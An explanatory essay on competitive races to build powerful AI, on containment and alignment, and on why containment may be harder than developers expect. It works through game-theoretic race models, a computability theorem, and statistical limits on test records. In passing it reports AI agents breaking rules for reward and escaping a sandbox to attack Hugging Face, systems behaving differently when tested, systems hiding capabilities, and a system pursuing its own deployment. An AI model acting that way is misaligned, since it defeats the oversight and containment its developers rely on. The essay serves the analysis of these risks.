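# Races to build powerful AI and the risk of underestimating how hard it is to contain

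## Containment, races and two ways to reach the same disaster

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to be the first to build an AI system much more powerful than any other. In most accounts, the prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or superintelligence, which would do them far better. The companies competing include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

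The danger here is that a developer wrongly believes it can keep such a system within set limits, and goes ahead because a rival is close. This requires both the mistaken belief and the rival. Without a rival, the developer could spend another year checking whether its limits hold. If it had a rival but understood the risk accurately, it might still go ahead, but it would be taking the risk knowingly, which is a different problem with different remedies.

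### Containment and alignment

Containment means keeping an AI system's actions and effects within limits its developer sets, whatever the system tries to do. The developer can limit which files, machines, networks and bank accounts the system can reach, whom it can communicate with (including other AI systems), and what it can do without a person's approval. The developer can also make sure that someone can stop the system partway through a task. For example, a company that lets an AI system rewrite its billing software might run the system on a computer with no internet connection, give it invented customer records, and have an engineer read every change before it goes live. These measures don't rely on the system having good intentions, since it couldn't send the records over the internet even if it tried.

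The other approach is to make the system want what its developer wants. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of some other entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. ("Want" is shorthand here and implies nothing about consciousness. A chess program pursues checkmate well enough without any.)

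The mathematician Norbert Wiener connected the two ideas in 1960, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. It follows that a developer who is not sure of the purpose should be able to interfere with the machine after starting it.

Developers cannot easily be sure that a system is aligned. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that training rewards a system for what it does, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. They also cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A developer therefore relies most on containment when it doubts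 that its system is aligned, which is also when overestimating containment is most dangerous.

### What makes a contest a race

A contest is a race when finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, so each competitor gains by moving faster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, think AI development increasingly fits that description, because the first company to reach a key capability can take market share, attract the best talent and data, and set the industry's standards. Some writers believe the prize is larger for states, because the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others.

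People can behave as if they were in a race when they are not. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) imagines a hall full of chess champions playing aggressively for prizes that all go to the best checkers player. However hard they play, they do not face the incentives of a chess tournament. Similarly, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not mean that building fast is their best selfish move. One side can win an ordinary arms race, but with AI, as Grace wrote in a 2023 essay for Time, the winner may be the AI itself. In that case, rushing can leave even those who rush worse off. Whether it does depends on things nobody has measured well, such as how much safety a slower pace adds and how bad it is to come second.

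Effort or time spent on safety usually slows a developer down or makes its system less capable. Without this safety-performance trade-off, speed would do little harm. Suppose a delivery app gives each order to whichever bicycle courier reaches the restaurant first. A courier who spends ten minutes working on the brakes before a shift may lose one order, while a courier who fits a speed limiter may lose one every hour. AI developers face both kinds of loss. Months of testing delay a release, and a system that has no internet connection and must wait for a person's approval gets less done for as long as it is contained.

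When one company decides to test less, Grey and Segerie write, its expected market position improves and its competitors' positions worsen, so they cut their testing to match. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, with less safety than any of them would have preferred. The trade-off between testing and market position does not by itself force this outcome. Drug companies also compete hard, but regulators reject drugs that lack extensive safety testing, and the maker of a harmful drug faces massive liability. Grey and Segerie found little comparable regulation or liability for AI in 2025.

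### Missing the danger and accepting it

Developers can release a dangerous system because they do not see the danger, or because they see it but worry that a rival might finish first.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two differ. Suppose a developer values finishing first without a disaster at 100 points and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Releasing its system now has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but the developer thinks the chance is 35 per cent. With no rival in sight, it could wait until further safety work had reduced the risk to 10 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 90 points, while releasing now appears to be worth 65. The developer waits, so its underestimate of the risk does no harm.

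Now suppose a rival will finish first if the developer waits. The rival has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the developer values a safe win for the rival at 50 points, so waiting is now worth only 40 (80 per cent of 50). Going ahead still looks worth 65, so the developer goes ahead. But going ahead is really worth 30, so by its own standards the developer should have waited. The developer makes the same mistake in both cases, but the mistake leads it to proceed only when there is a rival.

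Better information would have changed that developer's decision, but not the decision of one that dreads its rival and values a safe win for the other side at only 10 points. Even knowing that going ahead carries a 70 per cent chance of disaster, this developer values waiting at 8 points and going ahead at 30. Everyone who doesn't care which of the two wins then faces a 70 per cent chance of disaster when it could have been 20. Changing this developer's decision would take something that alters the stakes or the rival's behaviour, such as an agreement between the two or a regulator over both.

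Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expect governments to reason in this second way. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind. Rendall and colleagues also worry about ignorance. They think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that apparent success in aligning early systems could make everyone complacent. They see one benefit in this ignorance, because a government that thinks superintelligence is fantasy has less reason to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

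Critch and Krueger's typology keeps the two failures apart, though not quite along the same line. They confine themselves to the worst case, a system whose deployment humanity would not survive, and they sort the ways of getting there by asking questions in order:

- Was no single team mainly responsible for the system? Then it is uncoordinated development.
- Did the team fail to recognise that the system would have effects on the scale of human civilisation that nobody could stop? That is unrecognised prepotence, "prepotent" being their word for such a system.
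- Did the team fail to recognise that the system was misaligned, which for them means unsurvivable? That is unrecognised misalignment.
- Did the system get out without the team's permission? That is involuntary deployment.
- If the answer to all of these is no, the deployment was voluntary.

Critch and Krueger treat an unsafe development race as a hazardous social condition that makes the events on this list more likely, not as one of the events. Teams that know about the alignment problem may still divert resources from safety to beat the competition, which raises the odds of the first three events. Security is also harder to build in a hurry, so systems get out more easily. And a military or terrorist group might deliberately deploy its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors.

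A containment failure most resembles involuntary deployment. One example of involuntary deployment is a running system that acquires its own deployment as a goal and finds a way to achieve it. In that scenario, the developers already suspect that the system is dangerous and have security measures in place, but they overestimate how well those measures will contain it. This is a narrower mistake than not seeing the danger at all, and probably an easier one to make, because a team can take the danger seriously and still misjudge its security.

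A developer that gambles because of a rival fits the typology less well. Critch and Krueger's examples of voluntary deployment involve people who are indifferent to human survival, malicious or morally confused. A worried company that accepts a one-in-five risk is none of these. Their questions also call for a yes or no answer, but developers judge danger in probabilities, and a company can "recognise" a danger while estimating it at half its true size.

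### What a developer may not know

A developer in a race makes decisions without knowing how far its rival has got, how capable its own system is, or how dangerous that system is.

The rival's progress is hard to judge even when there are measurements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but people still talked about China catching up, partly because they suspected the benchmarks were missing something.

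Developers know less about their own systems than one might hope. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capability imprecise and often inaccurate. They add that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Critch and Krueger suggested in 2020 that selection might favour systems that hide their dangerous capabilities, because developers would hold back those that did not.

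Experts disagree widely about the danger. Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and nearly half thought high-level machine intelligence would carry at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, while the rest put the chance lower. A developer that wants to believe the risk is small can therefore find credible experts who support almost any estimate.

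Most formal models of races deal with the first two kinds of ignorance. For example, the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016 varies what teams know about their own and each other's capability, but assumes that every team understands how skimping on safety raises the risk. The third kind matters most for containment, and evidence about it often comes late. A developer can learn about a rival's capability when the rival releases its product, and about its own by running more tests. But the surest proof that containment was too weak is a system that has escaped it. Small escapes can serve as warnings, but a large enough one would leave nobody able to learn from it.

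### The dispute over a race between the United States and China

All this assumes there is a rival, but people disagree about whether the United States and China are racing each other to superintelligence.

Many people in Washington assume there is an AI race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The title of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan includes "Winning the Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

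Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts only half of that. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, sets out much of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through existing industries. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company with AGI ambitions, raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to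 China under certain conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, had already concluded that no race to AGI was under way.

The case is good but not conclusive. It comes from a fairly small circle (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the "Triple Risk" paper, with one co-author), and it rests on public documents and visible spending. The Chinese government makes its decisions in private, so the absence of a documented crash programme is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all voiced ambitions to build AGI. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* takes a middle position, arguing that the competition is real but that the idea of a single decisive finish line deserves more doubt than it gets. That seems about right. Ferguson and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree that American companies are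 racing each other, and that race is enough to put a developer under pressure.

The sceptics' greatest fear is that belief in a race will create one. Developers and governments act on what they believe about their rivals, and in the numerical example above, an imagined rival would have changed the developer's decision just as a real one would. Grace objects that talk of a race also serves as an excuse for imposing risks on other people and for giving up on coordination, because it presents the other side as determined to win whatever happens. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. There are small signs of how that could happen. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in the summer of 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that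 the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

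## Why containment may be harder than its builders think

Researchers were writing about the difficulty of containment long before AI systems were powerful enough to need much of it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied a system that only answers questions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked what a container for testing powerful systems would have to do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, made the boldest claim, that total containment is impossible in principle. That claim got a lot of press, but more ordinary problems are probably a bigger threat to developers, such as the burden of isolating a system and the temptation to conclude too much from tests that find no problems.

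### A system that only answers questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied the Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. It can't send money or run code on anyone's computer. A person reads its answers and decides what to do. An oracle is about the most tightly contained system that is still useful, yet they found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Armstrong's follow-up, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, rates oracles as strictly safer than general AI systems but not particularly safe, because the people who read the answers can still be manipulated and may come to depend on the system.

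Dependence is the easier of these to overlook. Suppose a port authority asks an oracle every morning which ships to unload first. For a year the staff check its answers against their own plans and find them good, so the port moves the planners to other jobs. The oracle still only answers questions and its container is intact, but its answers now determine how the port operates, and the staff could not easily do without them. Containment is supposed to limit a system's effects as well as its actions, and a developer who only checks whether the system has stayed in its box would miss this change.

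### What isolation costs

Babcock and colleagues wanted a container in which researchers could safely test a system whose abilities and goals they did not understand. They set six requirements:

- The system has no channels in or out that its developers don't know about.
- It cannot alter the logs and debugging records of its own behaviour.
- Automatic checks shut it down if it strays, and it cannot remove them.
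- Developers can repeat a test on the same inputs and get the same result.
- After a test, they can return the hardware to a clean state.
- Experiments running at the same time cannot communicate with each other.

In 2016 no available software met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues thought someone could build such software, mostly from existing techniques, but they were less sure that developers would accept the burden of using it. They sorted containment into three levels by the size of that burden. Light containment, such as keeping an off-button within reach, takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or the people developing it. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for example by allowing it to answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions.

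Most earlier containment proposals called for heavy measures, which Babcock and colleagues thought competitive projects would find too burdensome. They thought AI research in 2016 needed nothing more than light measures, and they saw little chance that anyone would adopt more. But they doubted that light measures would be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues now think the early stages of self-improvement have arguably begun, because AI engineering relies so much on AI coding agents.

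An AI system earns back its cost only through outputs that people act on, and every such output is a channel out of the container. A perfectly isolated system would therefore earn nothing. Alfonseca and colleagues make much the same point, noting that the most secure method could make the AI useless and so defeat the purpose of building it.

Take again the company whose AI system rewrites its billing software. Suppose the system can produce 300 changes a day and the engineer can read 30. If she reads every change before it goes live, the company can use only a tenth of the system's work. A rival that reads one change in ten can use all of it, so the company starts checking only a sample too. A few months later it replaces the invented customer records with real ones, because the invented ones keep missing odd cases. Then it connects the system to the internet so that it can look up changes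 in tax law. Each step has a sensible business reason, but each widens a channel that containment had narrowed, and the company weakens its containment without ever deciding to give it up.

Competition also gives people at the company a motive to believe that each restriction does little. If nothing went wrong after they loosened the last one, that will look like evidence for their belief.

### The argument from computability

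Alfonseca and colleagues set cost aside and imagine a best case in which a perfect container already exists. Human experts test a superintelligent system inside it to decide whether and when to let it out. The theorem is about whether the experts could ever verify that the system is harmless before releasing it, and has little to do with how strong the container is.

The argument rests on the halting problem, which is to find one general procedure that always determines correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will finish (halt) or run for ever on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

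Alfonseca and colleagues get from halting to harm in a few steps:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and ask whether it halts. T is a sealed-off calculation, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program with two instructions: run T, then do something harmful.
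4. The new program reaches its second instruction only if T finishes. So it is harmful if T halts and harmless if T runs for ever.
5. Give the new program to the harm-checker. Its answer also reveals whether T halts, and this works for every T.
6. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. So there is no perfect harm-checker.

The argument so far applies to programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine must be able to run any program that any computer could run, with the state of the world as its input. Judging the machine would then involve judging arbitrary programs, which no single procedure can do.

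Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a more natural example than the program in step 3, which nobody would write. Goldbach's conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Pérez-Acle's program checks the even numbers one by one and opens a safe if it finds an exception, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. It passed all of Pérez-Acle's tests, the longest of which ran for a million steps, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

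His version also shows that it can be easier to catch a breach than to rule one out. A gatekeeper who watches long enough will catch every program that opens the safe, but no general method can clear every program that never will. Leaks of secrets are even harder to check for. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it has read. Two reports that agree so far may differ on the next line, so their agreement doesn't rule out a leak. If one report stops, an observer can't tell whether it has ended or is merely slow, so no general method can confirm every leak either.

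### What the theorem leaves open

The Max Planck Society, which employs two of the paper's authors, announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which the theorem does not establish. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied within two months. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes the main objection, which is that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas a developer wants to know about one. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Engineers have also proved that a far more complex program, an operating system, does what its designers specified.

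The paper's definition of containment is also more demanding than it looks. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. A gatekeeper who refuses every program prevents harm but fails this definition, as does one who refuses whatever she cannot verify. The theorem rules out a perfect gatekeeper but not a cautious one. Pérez-Acle describes a checkable list that a cautious gatekeeper can have, which includes every program she must allow and none that she must refuse. Doubtful programs may be on the list or off it.

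If a cautious gatekeeper can verify only a fifth of the programs that a system writes, the developer loses the other four fifths, most of which may be harmless. A rival with a laxer gatekeeper can use such programs. So this way around the theorem brings back the conflict between isolation and usefulness.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They accept that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works for restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling. They think a superintelligence could never be so restricted, because people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, with the whole world as its input. CSER answers that developers could build even a very capable system so that it does not run arbitrary programs. That was easier to imagine in 2021 than now, when AI agents routinely write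 and run code. Still, the programs an agent writes to finish a job are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation in principle, and CSER points out that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle.

Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs in simulation and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it comes from programs built to cause it and rarely arises by chance. This should reassure people who check ordinary software, but it is less reassuring for containment, which has to hold whatever the system tries to do.

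CSER has the stronger argument about the theorem, but it never claimed that advanced AI would be easy to predict in practice. It calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede, though their title doesn't reflect it, that in the best case developers will have to live with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". People already live with such a risk when they open an app on a phone, since nobody has proved that doing so won't set off a chain of events ending in a nuclear war. Developers therefore have to work out how small the error rate is, and will usually try to do so by testing.

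### What a clean test record shows

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that one working attack proves a system unsafe, but no list of passed tests can establish that no attack exists, because that claim covers infinitely many cases. Using a very good AI system to search for attacks doesn't change this, since any search that has to stop at some point will wrongly report no flaw in infinitely many flawed programs. On their terms, a developer with a clean record but no proof is only guessing that the system is safe, even if the guess is right.

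That standard is all or nothing, and most developers would settle for knowing that failures are rare, which statistics can help establish. Suppose a system breaks its limits with a fixed probability *p* each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

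After 3,000 clean runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent per run. If the developer runs the system a million times, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,000 failures, though the true number might be zero. The test results are consistent with both, but a team that has watched 3,000 runs without a problem will find it hard to imagine 1,000 failures.

To bring the bound down to one failure per million runs, the developer would need three million clean runs. If checking the record of each run takes someone ten minutes, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, which a small team can manage in a few weeks. Three million take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of work for one person. Automatic checks would help if they catch the failures that matter. Each run also risks causing the failure that the test is meant to detect. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that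 the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

Even the 3/*n* bound is too optimistic in most real cases, because it assumes that test runs resemble later runs. Inside the container, the customer records are invented and the stakes are low, and a capable system might notice the difference. Babcock and colleagues expected systems that knew they were being tested to try to pass, even if they lacked the property being tested. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass 3,000 runs or three million, but the bound would apply only to its behaviour in tests.

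The assumption that the runs are independent is just as doubtful. Suppose the 3,000 runs are really ten situations repeated 300 times each, and the system always responds the same way to a given situation. The developer then has only ten observations, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is about 26 per cent. Failures can also cluster in use. According to Kang and Kim, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. An average failure rate gives little idea of the damage when hundreds of copies fail together.

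A container's failure rate depends on what is inside it, so the count of clean runs has to start again when the system changes. Even 3,000 clean runs with one model are weak evidence that the container will hold a more capable successor. Kang and Kim's analysis helps explain why. Within the same number of attempts, a better searcher finds flaws that a weaker one would have missed, so an unchanged container can become much less safe. A developer in a race replaces its models often and is tempted to carry the old record over to the new one, because starting again takes weeks of testing that its rival may be skipping.

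### The case for treating containment as ordinary security

A security engineer might find much of this exaggerated. Web browsers run code written by strangers every day. Nobody has proved browsers safe, and they do fail, but companies repair the flaws and the same attack rarely works for long. On this view, containment is a branch of computer security that has no final solution and doesn't need one, because it improves with practice.

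Babcock and colleagues are not optimists about AI, but they make much of the case that containment can work. They describe containing AGI as a special case of dealing with untrusted code, an old and well-studied problem. They would give each program access only to what its task requires and layer several safeguards, so that a flaw in one does not open the whole container. Intrusion detection would alert the developers in time to shut the system down before it got further. They thought that no single existing tool was enough, but that a layered system could go "a considerable way towards solving the containment problem in practice".

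Layered defenses are attractive because an attack must get past every layer. If each of three layers fails independently once in a hundred attempts, all three fail together once in a million. More capable AI can also help the defenders, because the developer can use it to find more of the flaws before release. The July 2026 attack does not refute the engineer. OpenAI had reported that its sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agents ran) was "tested and validated", as Kang and Kim recount, so the tests clearly missed something. But security normally improves when people find out what the tests missed and repair it.

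This is the most convincing reply to the pessimists, and it is probably right for systems whose failures a company can survive and study. Its weakness is that it assumes layers fail independently. A system skilled enough to defeat one layer is more likely to defeat the next, so the chance that every layer fails could be far higher than one in a million. Practice also works best against opponents who improve slowly, but an AI developer tries to make the contained system more capable with every version.

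Whether containment practice can keep up with AI capability is an open question, and comparing their rates of progress won't settle it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats capability and control as two quantities that may grow at different speeds. If capability grows faster, the gap between them widens, but existing safeguards may still have margin to spare, and a gap may already be unsafe even if it isn't growing.

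Babcock and colleagues wanted researchers to start building containers early, while there was no pressure to get everything right on the first attempt. Developers in a race are trying to save months, but Babcock and colleagues noted that software typically takes years of development and careful inspection before people trust it with safety-critical work.

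## Race models in which the danger is known

A developer that would be delayed by months if it contained its system properly has to decide how much delay to accept. Race models treat that decision as a game in which each competitor chooses how careful to be, knowing that more care means slower progress. The modeller then works out which choices no competitor would want to change. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of this kind, which several later papers extend.

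### The basic model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works safely is the winning team's *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

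A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The developer in the earlier example that valued a rival's safe win at 50 points out of 100 has an enmity of 0.5.

The maximum, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That rarely makes up for a lack of skill if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by taking enough risk. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that reuses the model, a higher µ means a firm will probably give up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety.

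Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams could reach one gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

The easiest case to solve is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The solution takes five steps:

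1. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
3. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/µ.
4. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever this team wins, which happens one time in *n*. That costs ε/*n*.
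5. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *s* = µ/(*en*). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives *s* = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. To see why, suppose one team cuts its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 per cent, but its AI now works safely only 90 per cent of the time, so its chance of winning safely falls slightly, to about 49.5 per cent. The result is fragile because these values are exactly at the threshold where total safety stops being worthwhile. If µ were 1.9, the risk would be 5 per cent.

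With five teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises to 60 per cent. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. But each team now wins only one race in five, so it less often bears the added risk from its own cut.

### Why knowing more adds risk

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they will probably lose anyway, and so seldom face the consequences of cutting their precautions.

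If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To win, the runner-up has to undercut the leader's safety, *s*, by at least Δ, so the best it can get by winning is *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by undercutting once *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level, again up to a maximum of 1. This means a leader that is only just ahead has to choose a low level of safety to stay there, and a larger lead lets it be more careful.

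Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk in each case:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Its own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |
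| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if µ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk goes from 0 when nobody knows anything to 1/3 when each team knows its own capability, and to 5/12 when all capabilities are public. The next table gives the risks at maximum enmity (*e* = 1) for other cases as well:

| Teams | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
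|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Information about the teams' capabilities adds risk because a team can use it to judge when cutting its precautions would benefit it. A team without this information can't tell whether it is weak with little to lose or strong with a rival close behind, so it acts as if it were average.

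Making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the lead. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.9, µ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader knows that it is as strong as a team can be and takes every precaution. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that its lead is only 0.1, so it cuts its safety to 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster. If the capabilities are instead 1.4 and 0.2, a leader that knows only its own capability runs a 30 per cent risk, because the other team might be stronger. With public information, it knows that it is far ahead and runs no risk.

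Public information makes lopsided races safer and close races much more dangerous. The harm usually outweighs the benefit when µ is large. With private information, the risk is high only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, but with public information it is high whenever the top two teams are close to each other, even if both are very strong.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42 per cent when information is public and 56 per cent when it is private. With public information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 also halves the lead a team needs to be fully safe, from 1 to 0.5. When a team knows only its own capability, the capability it needs to be fully safe falls by only a quarter, from 2 to 1.5.

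Armstrong and colleagues suggest that governments and developers could merge teams, or reduce enmity by sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Funders could favour lines of research in which recklessness gains little. The advice about information is harder to use. Ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but nobody can make a developer forget what it knows about its own system. Secrecy is safer where µ or enmity is high, but they admit that it undermines the trust that agreements need.

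### Adding luck to the race

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Research doesn't work like that, since a weaker team sometimes has the crucial idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs for a race between two states, but they add luck. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). (This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.)

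The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance wins it. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and 88 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, any lead becomes certain to win, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness is low when nobody is sure how to build the technology, and high when the next version improves on the last. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, so extra spending might have gained a country very little. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take.

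The effect of luck is clearest when two states know they are exactly equal. Without luck, neither takes any precautions, because the other could win by being very slightly more reckless, so safety is 0 and disaster is certain. With luck, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by only about *m*ε/4. The expected gain is *m*ε*se*/4, and the expected loss from the extra risk is ε/2, because the state wins half the time. Setting the two equal gives *s* = 2/(*me*), again with a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is then 90 per cent when *m* is 20, 60 per cent when *m* is 5, and zero when *m* is 2 or less.

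As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, states that know only their own capability raise their safety only gradually, while close rivals whose capabilities are public raise theirs quickly. A state with private information faces a rival that is usually some distance ahead or behind, and a little luck seldom changes the result of an uneven race.

This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information safer than private unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information stops being safer at about *m* = 6. At those values of µ and *e*, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give almost exactly the same risk for private and public information, 49.5 per cent, so the difference in the simulation comes from luck alone. At *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 per cent, so public information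 can be safer even when the better performer usually wins.

The two papers disagree because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best performer always wins. In both papers, more enmity never makes the race safer, and a state that doesn't know its own capability is at least as safe as one that does.

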